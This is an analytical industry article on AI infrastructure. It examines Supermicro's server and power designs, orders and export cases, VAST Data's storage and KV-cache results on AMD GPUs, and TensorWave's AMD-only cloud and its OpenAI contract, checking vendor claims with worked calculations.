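Supermicro's Vik Malyala argues for more CPUs because companies are changing how they use language models. In the older method, retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents, adds them to the question and calls the model once for an answer. An agent can divide the job among several sub-agents, each of which plans and acts over many rounds.

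In the earlier example of a company's supplier contracts, the main agent might start one sub-agent for each of 40 contracts. Each sub-agent alternates between the model on the GPU and ordinary programs on the CPU, such as one that opens the file and another that calculates the expiry date. The main agent tracks all 40 jobs, restarts those that fail and combines the results. One question therefore produces hundreds of small tasks, many of which don't use a GPU.

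The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many CPUs a company needs. Agents spend much of their time waiting. Suppose a sub-agent takes 60 seconds: 20 for the model, 10 for programs on the CPU and 30 for a reply from an outside website. Two thirds of the delay then occurs outside the GPU, yet the CPU is busy for only 10 seconds and can serve other sub-agents during the rest. A CPU twice as fast would shorten the job by 5 seconds. Malyala's figure of 50 to 80% referred to delay, so a company can't use it to work out how many CPUs it needs without knowing how much of that delay is waiting.

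Supermicro's sales provide some indirect evidence. Liang said in August that about 70% of its recent orders were for "pure AI" and the other 30% for CPU servers and for AI that runs on CPUs or near the user. Revenue from enterprises and resellers in the quarter to June was 172% higher than a year earlier. But finance chief David Weigand attributed the recent increase in demand to customers upgrading their computing, storage and networks with more efficient CPUs. These customers may be replacing old servers for reasons that have little to do with agents.

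When an analyst asked whether agents were changing the mix of orders, Liang called it complicated and said he expected the GPU share to keep growing in the long term. If he meant the share of revenue, Su's forecast could still come true, because a data centre can buy one CPU per GPU and still spend far more on GPUs. His answer suggests that CPUs add to Supermicro's GPU business rather than replace it.

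Supermicro also has a financial reason to promote the idea. Liang told analysts that CPU servers and storage earn higher margins than large GPU orders. A buyer can test the idea by running its own agents for a week and recording how busy the CPUs are and how often they leave the GPUs idle.

### One power system for both kinds of rack

An ordinary server runs on alternating current (AC), which its own power supplies convert to the direct current (DC) that chips use. In Helios, shared equipment does the conversion, and a metal bar in the rack, called a bus bar, carries the power to the trays. Malyala told SiliconANGLE that Supermicro is redesigning its Hyper, CloudDC and Twin servers to also draw power from a DC bus bar. Data centres could then install them beside Helios without a separate power system.

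Supermicro's dense FlexTwin already moves toward the Helios rack design. It fits Open Rack version 3, a single-width rack that is related to the Helios frame and also has a bus bar.

The saving comes mostly from sharing spare parts. Suppose a rack holds 40 servers that each use 1 kilowatt. If each server has two power supplies, either of which can run it alone, the rack contains 80 supplies with a total capacity of 80 kilowatts for a 40-kilowatt load. With a bus bar and shared 5-kilowatt converters, eight converters can carry the load and a ninth is the spare, totaling 45 kilowatts. The operator buys and maintains fewer parts, and the servers have more room for other components. Technicians can also work with one kind of power equipment across the site.

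These numbers are only an illustration, and SiliconANGLE's account of the interview gives no figure for the savings. Any reduction in the electricity bill is likely to be small, because good server power supplies already waste only a few per cent. A fault in the shared bar can also stop a whole rack, and a company whose racks supply only alternating current would have to replace or convert them. The change makes most sense for new data centres that plan to install Helios anyway.

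### What the $60 billion figure measures

SiliconANGLE reported in July that Supermicro had a $60 billion backlog of orders it had accepted but not yet delivered. On the August call, however, Weigand said the company had received "over $60 billion in new orders" in the three months to June. He described the backlog as a record, but his prepared remarks gave no total for it.

The two amounts are different, though they may be close. The backlog at the end of a quarter is the backlog at the start, plus new orders, minus deliveries and cancellations. Supermicro's sales that quarter were $11.1 billion. If customers cancelled nothing, the backlog at the end of June was at least $49 billion plus the backlog at the end of March.

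Later sales suggest that many of the orders are real. secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026) summarises the results Supermicro filed with the US securities regulator on 3 November. Sales in the quarter to September were about four times those of a year earlier and well above the company's August forecast of $14.5 to $15.5 billion. Supermicro now expects sales of $72 to $82 billion for the financial year ending in June 2027.

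Weigand said Supermicro tries "as much as possible" to obtain orders that customers can't cancel, which implies that they can cancel some. The company also depends heavily on a few buyers, and one large data-centre customer provided 28% of its revenue in the last financial year.

Malyala said the orders reflected wider adoption by banks and other enterprises, which is partly true. Enterprise and reseller revenue in the September quarter was 229% higher than a year earlier, but it made up only 25% of the total, while large data centres and equipment makers accounted for 74%. Supermicro didn't break down the $60 billion by chipmaker on the call, so the figure can't be used to measure demand for Helios or AMD.

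### Parts, time and cash

In July, Malyala was most worried about memory. He said Supermicro was dealing directly with the main memory makers, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, to secure its share of their output. A server can't ship with half its memory missing, so a shortage of one part can delay the whole server.

The shortage continued into November. Management said demand exceeded the supply of key components, including GPUs. Hess (2026), in *Supermicro eyes faster cash conversion as turnaround times shrink to 74 days*, reported that the company kept its sales outlook cautious for this reason. Turnaround time had fallen to 74 days from about 100 three quarters earlier, and Supermicro is aiming for 50. According to AlphaSense, this figure measures inventory and production time. A customer may wait much longer if the GPUs arrive late or its own building isn't ready. About $2.3 billion of the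 September quarter's revenue came from systems that Supermicro had originally expected to deliver earlier.

Scarcity can also give a seller pricing power, which SiliconANGLE (2026) credited for Supermicro's gross margin of 17.6% in the June quarter, more than double the company's forecast. Weigand instead attributed about three quarters of the improvement over the previous quarter to the mix of customers and products, partly because several contracts had slipped into later quarters. He attributed the rest to lower tariffs and smaller write-downs of stock. His account fits the September quarter, when the margin fell to 12.8% and AI systems rose from 59% to 71% of revenue.

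Large GPU orders also tie up a lot of cash. In the June quarter, Supermicro held inventory for an average of 119 days and waited 59 days for customers to pay, but it paid suppliers after 29 days. It therefore financed each sale for about 149 days (119 + 59 − 29). Its operations used $6.8 billion of cash in the financial year to June, and it raised $5.6 billion from investors that month to pay for its growth.

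At the end of September, Supermicro had $6.9 billion in cash and $8.6 billion in bank debt and convertible notes. Its operations used another $434 million that quarter. This looks manageable for now, but it leaves limited room for faster growth. Liang said in August that the company had enough cash for sales of $65 to $72 billion but might need more at $80 billion, which is now within its forecast. In November, management said it had no current plans to sell more shares and would consider borrowing if necessary.

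### The export cases

Supermicro also faces legal trouble in the United States, where prosecutors are pursuing a case about a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Ting-Wei Sun had pleaded guilty. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges against him.

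Prosecutors in Taiwan have also brought a case, charging nine people in August with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026). Two worked for Supermicro and one for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that Supermicro dismissed several people after an investigation into the $2.5 billion scheme, and that the company says senior management did not know about the transactions.

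The American case concerns Nvidia hardware, and neither case has visibly slowed Supermicro's deliveries, since sales have risen sharply while both were under way. The cases could still affect Helios customers indirectly. Penalties or tighter export checks could delay shipments abroad, and a chipmaker short of GPUs could favour a builder with fewer legal problems. A customer that needs racks by a fixed date could reduce this risk by also asking HPE or Lenovo for a quote.

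## VAST Data: storage that keeps the GPUs supplied

VAST Data's software provides shared storage from which GPUs load models, documents and saved work. If the storage is too slow, the GPUs wait for data while their owner still pays for them. If a GPU costs $5 an hour, a rack of 72 costs $360 an hour, and waiting a tenth of the time wastes about $315,000 a year.

### Where GPUs wait for data

Training a language model on text requires little storage bandwidth. If each token takes up four bytes, a cluster that trains on 10 million tokens a second reads only 40 MB/s, far less than one modern drive can deliver. Images and video are much larger, so storage can limit how busy the GPUs are. If the GPUs could process 40 GB of video per second but the storage delivers only 30 GB, they can be busy at most 75% of the time. Some storage makers report how many GPUs they can keep busy. Nutanix, for example,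 told SiliconANGLE (2025) that its storage kept more than 1,000 GPUs 90% busy on an image-classification test. VAST gave no such figure in its July announcement with AMD.

A training run also saves checkpoints, copies of its state that let it restart after a failure. These are larger than the model because they include extra numbers that the training method tracks for each parameter. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters has a 36 TB checkpoint. Writing it at 100 GB/s takes six minutes, so a run that pauses once an hour to save would lose 10% of its time, compared with 1% at 1 TB/s. Many training programs avoid most of the pause by copying the state to CPU memory first, then writing it to the drives in the background.

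A GPU has to load a model before it can run it. A server with eight MI355X GPUs has 2.3 TB of HBM, which takes 23 seconds to fill at 100 GB/s and almost four minutes at 10 GB/s. The difference matters to a cloud provider that keeps switching models to follow demand, but hardly matters to a company that runs the same model for weeks.

Agents that search documents make many small reads, so the delay on each read matters more than total throughput. VAST's software includes a database that can find passages by meaning. According to Supermicro, the access rules on the original files carry over to the search results and the model's answers. A company needs this if its assistant must not reveal contracts to employees who aren't allowed to open them.

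The newest demand on storage comes from the KV cache, the model's working memory of a conversation. *Introducing ROCm™ AMD Infinity Context* (Frick and Bates, 2026) puts the price of the previous generation's HBM at about $50 per gigabyte. At that price, the HBM needed to keep 300 conversations of 50 GB each would cost $750,000, even while most of the users were reading or away from their desks. Keeping the same conversations on drives would cost a small fraction of that.

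### VAST's architecture and the Supermicro server

In the interview series, the partners described a storage system that combines AMD's EPYC CPUs, Supermicro's H14 servers and the VAST AI Operating System. Supermicro sells it as the EBox. The company launched the first version in 2024, and the second uses fifth-generation EPYC CPUs. Each EBox is a flat server with one CPU, up to 12 drives and three slots for network cards.

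VAST calls its architecture Disaggregated Shared-Everything, or DASE. In many older storage clusters, each server controls its own drives, so an overloaded server slows access to everything on its drives. VAST divides the work between two kinds of program. DNodes make drives available over the network, and CNodes receive requests from users and can read any drive in the cluster. If one CNode fails, another can take over its requests without copying data first. A customer who needs more processing but not more storage can add only CNodes.

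The EBox runs both programs on the same server, which saves space and power. But a customer who buys only EBoxes benefits less from the separation, because each new one adds a CPU and drives together. The software removes duplicate data. It also spreads error-correcting information across the cluster so it can rebuild the contents of a failed drive.

Ben Lee of Supermicro told SiliconANGLE that the CPU has to connect the drives to the network cards and still have enough computing power left for the storage software.

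### The balance between drives and network

John Mao's balloon comparison follows from the path the data takes. A storage server reads from its drives, passes the data through the CPU's connections and usually its memory, and sends it out over the network. The slowest stage sets the speed of the whole path:

Delivered throughput = the smallest of (total drive speed, total network speed, what the CPU's lanes can carry, what its memory can carry)

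The CPU connects to drives and network cards over parallel PCIe links called lanes. A drive normally uses four lanes, and a fast network card uses 16. AMD (2026) lists PCIe Gen 5 at 32 gigabits per second per lane, or 4 GB/s in each direction. A drive's four lanes can therefore carry up to 16 GB/s each way, and fast drives of this generation read at about 14 GB/s.

An EBox with 12 such drives can read 168 GB/s, but two 400 Gb/s network cards can send only 100 GB/s. The CPU's memory can handle more than that. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) lists 614 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the fifth-generation EPYC, enough to deliver 307 GB/s if each byte enters and leaves memory once. The network cards therefore limit the server to 100 GB/s, and faster drives would make no difference.

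Suppose the owner now replaces one kind of part at a time:

| Configuration | Drives | Network | CPU memory | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Gen 5 drives, two 400-gigabit cards | 168 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 307 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Same server, two 800-gigabit cards | 168 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 307 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Gen 6 server with the same drives and 800-gigabit cards | 168 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 168 GB/s |
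| Gen 6 server with drives twice as fast | 336 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

The new network cards double the network's nominal speed but deliver only 28% more data, because a 16-lane Gen 5 slot can carry no more than 64 GB/s. A Gen 6 server removes that limit, and the drives become the bottleneck. With faster drives, the network becomes the bottleneck again.

These are upper limits for a single server. A cluster delivers less per server because a CNode often needs data from another server's drives. If ten EBoxes share the data evenly, nine tenths of what each CNode reads comes from other EBoxes. For every 100 GB that an EBox sends to users, it also sends 90 GB to the other EBoxes. If two 400-gigabit cards, with a combined 100 GB/s, carry all this traffic, each EBox can deliver about 53 GB/s to users (100 ÷ 1.9).

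One GPU server could take all the output of about two such EBoxes. The MI355X clusters in Supermicro's *Architecting Scalable Inference on AMD AI Platforms* (2026) have ten network cards for every eight GPUs. Eight of the cards probably connect the GPUs to one another, leaving two for storage and other traffic. At 400 gigabits per second each, those two can together receive 100 GB/s.

### PCIe Gen 6

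PCIe Gen 6 doubles the speed to 8 GB/s per lane in each direction, so a 16-lane slot can carry 128 GB/s, enough for an 800-gigabit card. Penny Tseng of AMD told SiliconANGLE that AMD would launch the first x86 CPU with Gen 6 around November. AMD and Intel processors use the x86 instruction set, so her claim doesn't cover Arm chips such as Nvidia's Vera.

The claim is probably right. Venice has Gen 6, Supermicro was shipping Venice servers by 11 November, and xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* puts Intel's next high-performance server chip in 2027.

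VAST expects Venice to double the input and output bandwidth of its next EBox and of the CBox, its chassis for CNodes. Each lane is twice as fast as in the previous generation, so the total doubles only if the number of lanes stays the same. StorageReview lists 128 lanes for the larger version of Venice, the same number AMD (2025) gives for the previous generation. But xpu.pub lists only 96, which would raise the total by only half (96 × 2 ÷ 128 = 1.5). Both sources list 128 lanes for the smaller version, which AMD plans to ship in the first half of 2027. The smaller version may suit storage better, since a storage server usually needs many connections more than it needs 256 cores.

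AMD has also measured a PCIe bottleneck on the GPU side. According to StorageReview, AMD kept a language model in CPU memory and streamed its parameters to a GPU while the model ran. The Gen 5 link reached 89 to 95% of its limit, while the memory ran at less than 10% of its own. AMD projected a gain of 1.8 to 1.9 times from Gen 6. The test doesn't show that Gen 6 will speed up a model that already fits in HBM.

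### The KV cache test on AMD hardware

Besides the ninefold reduction in the wait for the first token, Heilper and Nieh reported 9.7 times as many tokens per second when VAST's storage held the KV caches. They ran GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on one MI355X with up to 300 simultaneous sessions of about 120,000 tokens each.

The model takes roughly 60 GB at 4-bit precision, leaving about 228 GB of the GPU's memory for caches. VAST generally estimates 20 to 50 GB per conversation, so the GPU can hold caches for 4 to 11 conversations. Any others must be stored elsewhere or discarded. In the baseline, the GPU recomputed the conversation's cache at the start of each turn. In the comparison, an open-source program called LMCache fetched the saved cache from VAST's storage over an 800-gigabit network. The network carries up to 100 GB/s, so loading a 20 to 50 GB cache takes at least 0.2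 to 0.5 seconds.

A large gain is plausible under these conditions, but Heilper and Nieh exaggerate when they write that latency stays "perfectly stable" as sessions multiply. Their network can load at most two to five caches of that size per second. If 300 users returned at the same moment, the last would wait 1 to 2.5 minutes.

The gain also looks large because the baseline, recomputing everything, is the slowest option. The team also tested keeping caches in the GPU server's own CPU memory, a comparison buyers would want to see, but its headline ratios compare VAST's storage only with recomputation. Shared storage still has an advantage when there are many users. In an article about its work with the AI company Moonshot, AMD wrote that CPU memory can hold only a few terabytes of caches per server, while 300 long conversations may need 6 to 15 terabytes. Shared storage also lets another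 GPU server continue a conversation, which is harder when the cache is on a private drive in the first server.

VAST's own figures differ too. A summary on VAST Data's community forum gives gains of 5.8 times for the first token and 6.2 times for total output. The summary may describe an earlier version of the test. Even these lower gains would be valuable to a service with many long conversations.

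The average gain also depends on how often requests can use the saved cache. Suppose recomputing a conversation takes 4.5 seconds and loading it takes 0.5, a ninefold difference. If half of all requests continue a saved conversation, the average wait falls to 2.5 seconds, a 1.8-fold improvement. Agents are a promising case because they send the same long history to the model at every step. For them, the 9.7 figure is probably more useful. AMD argues in the Moonshot article that agents mostly wait for tools, so total output matters more than how soon the first token appears.

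The ninefold speedup may not carry over to Helios. Heilper and Nieh acknowledge that a slower GPU could show a larger gain, since recomputing would take longer. A faster GPU should therefore show a smaller one. The MI455X has about four times the peak 4-bit arithmetic of the MI355X, so in the best case it could cut the 4.5-second recompute time to about 1.1 seconds. If loading still took 0.5 seconds, the advantage would shrink from 9 times to just over 2. Doubling the network speed would raise it to 4.5 times. Faster GPUs thus make recomputing more attractive, and storage has to get faster to keep its advantage.

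### AMD's own cache software

AMD is adding KV cache storage to ROCm under the name AMD Infinity Context. When a request arrives, LMCache first checks HBM and CPU memory for the conversation's KV cache. If it finds nothing, it checks the storage system. The network card then moves the cache into the GPU's memory, bypassing the CPU's memory, and the model continues without reprocessing the earlier text.

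The first version uses a common standard for sharing files over a network, combined with direct transfers between machines' memory. VAST supports this, but Frick and Bates also name Dell, HPE and NetApp, so a customer who wants to store caches on AMD systems doesn't have to buy VAST. VAST can still compete on speed and its other features. According to the announcement in StorageNewsletter, it can delete caches automatically after a set time, which could matter to companies with confidential files because a cache contains information derived from the user's documents.

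### VAST's Nvidia products

VAST had already made a similar case for Nvidia's hardware. In January 2026, Mao told theCUBE (2026) how VAST would store KV caches for Vera Rubin, using Nvidia's network and its BlueField-4 processors. Converge Digest describes a closer integration than in the AMD test, with VAST's software running inside the GPU servers as well as on separate storage machines, which reduces copying and competition for the storage servers. In March, VAST's Andy Pernsteiner told SiliconANGLE (2026) that cache offloading with Nvidia's Dynamo software gave a tenfold improvement per GPU server. The Nvidia and AMD ratios each measure improvement over that system's own baseline, so they don't show that Nvidia's GPUs are better than AMD's at this task.

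On 25 February, Supermicro (2026) and VAST launched CNode-X, a storage system with built-in Nvidia GPUs. The GPUs convert documents into a form software can search by meaning, speed up the searches and run models. CNode-X combines the storage server from the EBox, which has an AMD CPU, with an Intel-based server that holds two Nvidia GPUs. The EBox also uses Nvidia network cards. AMD can therefore sell CPUs for an Nvidia-based product, and Nvidia earns money from storage that also serves AMD's GPUs.

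The July agreement was nevertheless a step forward for AMD. Fierce Network's *AMD is 1:1 with Nvidia in neoclouds, says VAST exec* (2026) calls it the two companies' first agreement to sell together, although VAST had used AMD chips for years. Mao said at least two cloud providers were installing 10,000 AMD GPUs alongside 10,000 from Nvidia. Such customers have good reason to want storage that works with both.

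### Storage for Helios

The EBox storage that the partners described in July can serve any GPU with a suitable network connection, so it was not specific to Helios. Frick and Bates listed Helios support in Infinity Context as "upcoming", with a preview of the software due in September and a launch in the fourth quarter.

VAST's reference architecture for Helios, which covers how much storage to install, was apparently unfinished in July. StorageReview's *VAST Data and AMD Claim 9x Faster Time-to-First-Token* reported that VAST, AMD and DriveNets were still developing it. The design DriveNets (2026) published with AMD on 22 July was for the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X.

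None of the three companies appears to have published a validated Helios design with VAST storage by early December. In late November, DriveNets' *AI networking and full-stack optimization for AMD clusters* still listed Helios under continuing research and development and offered a validated design only for the MI355X. VAST Data advertises "jointly validated" systems with AMD but doesn't name one for Helios.

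In the meantime, a buyer can roughly estimate how long it would take to load KV caches from storage. A model with three trillion parameters leaves about 28 TB of a Helios rack's memory for KV caches. Ten EBoxes that each deliver 53 GB/s would need about 53 seconds to fill that memory. That may be fast enough for a service that swaps only a few conversations at a time, but one that often moves thousands of users between racks would need more storage servers or faster network cards.

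The buyer should also order the storage early. Mao told Fierce Network that VAST, AMD and Nvidia all had long lead times, and that the gap between supply and demand had widened over the previous 12 months.

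## TensorWave: a cloud built only on AMD

TensorWave rents out time on AMD GPUs in data centres in Arizona, Florida and Pennsylvania, and offers no other maker's GPUs. Companies that can't get the power or the machines for their own AMD system can use this service instead.

### From FPGAs to GPUs

TensorWave's founders worked with AMD before they started a GPU cloud. Jeff Tatarchuk, a co-founder and the chief growth officer, told theCUBE that he and another founder used to run a cloud for FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. After AMD bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022, it sent them its newest FPGAs to debug and get running in the cloud. They also saw AMD's product plans. When the AI boom made GPUs scarce, they decided to be the first to install AMD GPUs in large numbers, and started TensorWave in 2023.

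Choosing AMD also meant competing with fewer neoclouds for GPUs. Tatarchuk counts more than 150 that use Nvidia and fewer than 10 that support AMD. These are rough numbers from an interested party, but a small newcomer would probably have waited a long time for Nvidia's GPUs.

The drawback was that most AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and many buyers doubted it would run on AMD's chips. Tatarchuk said TensorWave answered them with a 2023 test published by the software company Databricks, in which work moved from CUDA to ROCm without trouble.

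By May 2025 TensorWave had sold out its first GPUs, the MI300 generation, according to SiliconANGLE's *TensorWave raises $100M to build out AI training cluster data center* (2025). It was installing 8,192 of the next model, the MI325X, in Tucson, Arizona, with about 1,000 in place and the rest due by the end of June. Piotr Tomasik, the company's president, hinted at a customer who would pay $40 million over two years. That customer can't have rented the whole cluster, because the price would be only 28 cents per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, $40 million would rent about 1,100 GPUs for two years.

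A year later the company had three sites, each with 10,000 AMD GPUs and about 14 megawatts of capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center infrastructure startup TensorWave raises $350M* (2026). The GPU count looks high if the sites mostly hold the MI355X, because 14 megawatts would run only about 6,000 to 7,500 of these GPUs, based on Vik Malyala's estimate of their power needs. The sites probably contain many older chips that use less power, or the figures are heavily rounded.

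| Date | Stage | Size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | MI325X cluster in Tucson | 8,192 GPUs, about 1,000 of them installed |
| June 2026 | Three sites, after the MI355X joined the fleet in 2025 | About 30,000 GPUs of all types |
| July 2026 | Helios "adopted" | No figure |
| November 2026 | Helios contract with OpenAI | 457 megawatts, due from 2027 to early 2028 |

### What TensorWave has promised on Helios

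TensorWave (2026) wrote in a release on 23 July that it "has adopted" Helios, but didn't give the number of racks, the sites, the date or the price. The release names one customer, Featherless AI, which runs open models as a service. Featherless's chief executive, Eugene Cheah, praised TensorWave's knowledge of AMD hardware and expected TensorWave to be ready for AMD's next products. He didn't say that Featherless had reserved any Helios capacity.

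Converge Digest's *TensorWave Expands AI Cloud with AMD Helios Rackscale* made the plan sound further along than the release did. It reported that TensorWave was expanding "by deploying" Helios, but nothing in the release shows that a rack had arrived.

TensorWave announced a firmer commitment on 16 November, a six-year contract with OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that TensorWave will supply 457 megawatts of MI455X capacity in Helios racks at several US sites. The first part should come online in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. Neither company gave the contract's value or named the sites.

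They didn't give the number of GPUs either, but the available power limits it. If a Helios rack uses 245 to 275 kilowatts, 457 megawatts could run about 1,700 to 1,900 racks, or 120,000 to 134,000 GPUs. The real number will be lower because storage, network switches and separate CPU servers also need power.

All of this capacity is for OpenAI. TensorWave will need more racks to rent Helios to Featherless or anyone else, and it has announced no date or quantity for them. TensorWave doesn't appear to have had any Helios racks in service by early December 2026, so its other customers were still renting the MI355X and older GPUs.

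It is also unclear how the contract fits into OpenAI's larger plan. In its agreement with AMD, OpenAI (2025) committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and planned to start installing the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Dina describes the TensorWave contract as part of that partnership. But Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) points out that TensorWave hasn't confirmed whether its 457 megawatts count towards the 6 gigawatts or are additional. If they are part of the first gigawatt, TensorWave, a young company, is responsible for almost half of it.

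### Finding the power

TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed in November, according to Nexithon Technologies, and the OpenAI contract alone is 13 times that. The three sites in the June report add up to 42 megawatts. The two figures may be compatible if the 42 megawatts include cooling and electrical losses, since an overhead of 20% is normal for a data centre. TensorWave plans to grow from 225 employees to more than 1,000 by the end of 2027, but capacity per employee would still be about three times what it is today.

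Tatarchuk told theCUBE that GPUs were available and the main bottleneck was getting powered buildings quickly enough. In June TensorWave had leases for 500 megawatts, mostly not yet online, and chief executive Darrick Horton wanted to reach 2 gigawatts within a year. By November the company said it had "secured" more than 2 gigawatts. That would be very fast progress, but "secured" could mean anything from a finished building to an option on land.

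The history of TensorWave's largest known lease is a reason for caution. The company had agreed to rent a data centre from Fermi, a developer building a large energy and computing campus in Texas called Project Matador. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026), a notice from TensorWave's lawyers, called the lease binding. The lease covered 222 megawatts of total facility power and was worth about $6.5 billion to Fermi over 15 years.

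That comes to about $433 million a year, more than TensorWave had raised in its latest funding round. A developer usually borrows to build, and its lenders want to know that the tenant can pay for the whole term. In September Fermi (2026) announced that the two companies had postponed the closing to 31 October while they discussed a guarantee. AMD provided credit support for the first phase the following month, and Fermi's shares rose about 14%, Holloway (2026) reported in *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal*. The lease still fell through in early November, less than two weeks before the OpenAI announcement.

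TensorWave will need several sites of this size. With a 20% overhead, 222 megawatts of facility power would run about 185 megawatts of computers, two fifths of what OpenAI has ordered. A smaller agreement with the data-centre company TecFusions, signed in January, provides 20 megawatts in Pennsylvania and Arizona.

### The case for one supplier

Horton mainly argues that concentrating on one kind of hardware makes a cloud more reliable. He told SiliconANGLE that large clusters are hard to build and run, and that customers suffer if their provider isn't the best at it. Tatarchuk made a similar point about loyalty, saying that a company that divides its attention among chipmakers finds it harder to excel with any of them.

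The argument makes sense for large training runs, where a single failed GPU can stop all the others. If each GPU failed once in five years, a cluster of 8,192 would have a failure about every 5.3 hours. The cluster would lose about 16% of its time if staff took an hour to find each fault and restart the run, but less than 5% if they recognised the fault and restarted within 15 minutes. Engineers who work with one maker's drivers, network cards and cables every day should recognise more faults. A cloud with a single type of GPU can also keep one stock of spare parts.

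Horton also has a commercial reason, having told the *Wall Street Journal* that he doesn't like buying from monopolies because "you don't have a lot of leverage." But a cloud that buys only from AMD also gives up leverage. If AMD raises its prices, TensorWave can't credibly threaten to switch to Nvidia GPUs, because that would mean abandoning its AMD-only model. Its best protection is probably that AMD wants a successful showcase, which will matter less as AMD gains larger customers.

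Converge Digest lists AMD commitments of up to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Meta and up to 2 gigawatts for Anthropic. If AMD can't make enough GPUs, it will have to decide whose order to fill first. The OpenAI contract may help TensorWave, because a delay to TensorWave's order would also hurt OpenAI, AMD's most prominent customer.

Delays are a bigger danger for a cloud with one supplier. In February The Next Platform (2026) quoted a SemiAnalysis forecast that AMD would make Helios only in small volumes in 2026, with mass production and the first tokens from customers' production systems coming by the second quarter of 2027. AMD maintained that it was on schedule. TensorWave's own start date, the first half of 2027, is consistent with both accounts. If Helios slips further, a mixed cloud can sell more Nvidia capacity in the meantime, while TensorWave can only offer older AMD machines.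 A serious fault in ROCm or in one model of GPU could also affect most of TensorWave's fleet at once.

### Specialists and general clouds

Ilya Tabakh bases his case against the hyperscalers on what it takes to run a dense GPU hall, which he described to SiliconANGLE as a "more industrial type setting". An ordinary cloud data centre runs thousands of unrelated programs on separate servers. If a server fails, its programs restart on another and few customers notice. In a GPU cluster, thousands of chips work on one job, and the operator has to manage liquid cooling, very high currents and a network that every GPU depends on.

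He is right that the two jobs differ, but that doesn't mean Microsoft and Oracle, also Helios customers, are bad at the second. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helios rack-scale AI hardware platform at OCP Global Summit 2025* reported that Oracle planned to install 50,000 MI450-series GPUs starting in the third quarter of 2026, which would fill almost 700 racks and exceed TensorWave's whole fleet.

The age of a hyperscaler's existing buildings matters less than Tabakh suggests. Few older data centres can power a Helios rack, so hyperscalers and companies like TensorWave both have to build or convert halls. TensorWave must do this with far less money, and it has never run anything near 457 megawatts.

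Knowledge of AMD's hardware is a better argument for the specialist, at least for now. TensorWave has operated three generations of AMD GPUs and helped AMD fix ROCm, which many companies found harder to use and less reliable than CUDA. But Horton says ROCm is now "pretty much plug-and-play". If so, a general cloud needs less special knowledge to offer AMD GPUs, and TensorWave loses part of its advantage, though skill at keeping large clusters running would remain valuable.

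The OpenAI contract is the strongest evidence in TensorWave's favour, because OpenAI knows a great deal about large clusters and chose a specialist with 225 employees. OpenAI may have done so partly because computing capacity is scarce, and if so, the contract would be weaker evidence of how TensorWave compares with Oracle or Microsoft. A fair comparison would need figures for the uptime of each company's AMD clusters and how quickly each company restarts a failed training run.

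### ScalarLM

Most potential customers already have software that runs on Nvidia GPUs. TensorWave addresses this with ScalarLM, which can train, fine-tune and serve models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples.

Companies often use separate programs for training and inference. An insurer that wants a model to write letters about claims, for example, might fine-tune it in one program, then load the new parameters into another to test it. If the letters are poor, the engineers correct the training examples and start again. Each transfer takes work, and small differences between the programs, such as how they round numbers, can change the model's behaviour. A combined system can handle the transfer, so the engineers can repeat the cycle more often. Tabakh told SiliconANGLE that the aim is to let companies tune a model for their own use without first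 planning a data centre.

TensorWave calls ScalarLM "GPU-agnostic", meaning that it runs on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs without code changes. Some of this is easy because a trained model is mostly a file of numbers, which either maker's chips can read. PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use to write their models, also accepts largely the same commands on both and passes them to CUDA or ROCm.

The difficult part is the kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, as fast as a particular chip allows. A kernel written for an Nvidia GPU may fail or run slowly on an AMD one, so somebody has to write and maintain a second version. ScalarLM's developers can do this for the operations ScalarLM includes, but customers would still have to convert any kernels they wrote themselves.

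Code that runs on both chips may run much faster on one of them. AMD sped up the MI355X a hundredfold through software alone, which shows how much of a GPU's speed can go unused without optimized software. A customer therefore can't tell from a promise of "no code changes" how the move will affect its costs.

The evidence that models move smoothly between Nvidia and AMD GPUs comes mainly from TensorWave. Tatarchuk told theCUBE that Greg Diamos, who leads the work, was on Nvidia's original CUDA team and that ScalarLM lets enterprises switch between the two makers at scale. Diamos's background makes the claim more believable. The 2023 Databricks test shows that some AI software could already move to AMD, but it didn't test ScalarLM. No independent comparison of the same ScalarLM job on Nvidia and AMD GPUs appears to have been published by early December 2026.

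A customer could compare the two systems in a few days by fine-tuning the same model on the same examples on each, then measuring answer quality, tokens per second and the hours its engineers spent on repairs.

Portable software also makes it easier for customers to leave TensorWave. The company can accept this because far more customers start on Nvidia than on AMD, so it should gain more customers than it loses. AI coding agents may reduce the need for ScalarLM. Tatarchuk said that tools such as Codex and Claude Code already help write the software that AMD lacks, and any cloud or customer can use them to do this.

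### AMD as supplier, investor and guarantor

TensorWave raised $100 million in May 2025 and $350 million in June 2026. AMD Ventures and the investment firm Magnetar led both rounds. Including an earlier $43 million, the company has raised almost half a billion dollars. *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival* (Dina, 2026) put its value at $1.55 billion, nearly four times as much as a year before.

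The $350 million covers only a small part of what TensorWave plans. It comes to less than $3,000 for each of the 120,000 GPUs, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Most of the rest will presumably have to come from lenders, new investors or advance payments by OpenAI. Tatarchuk said in the interview about the June round that the company was already working on the next round.

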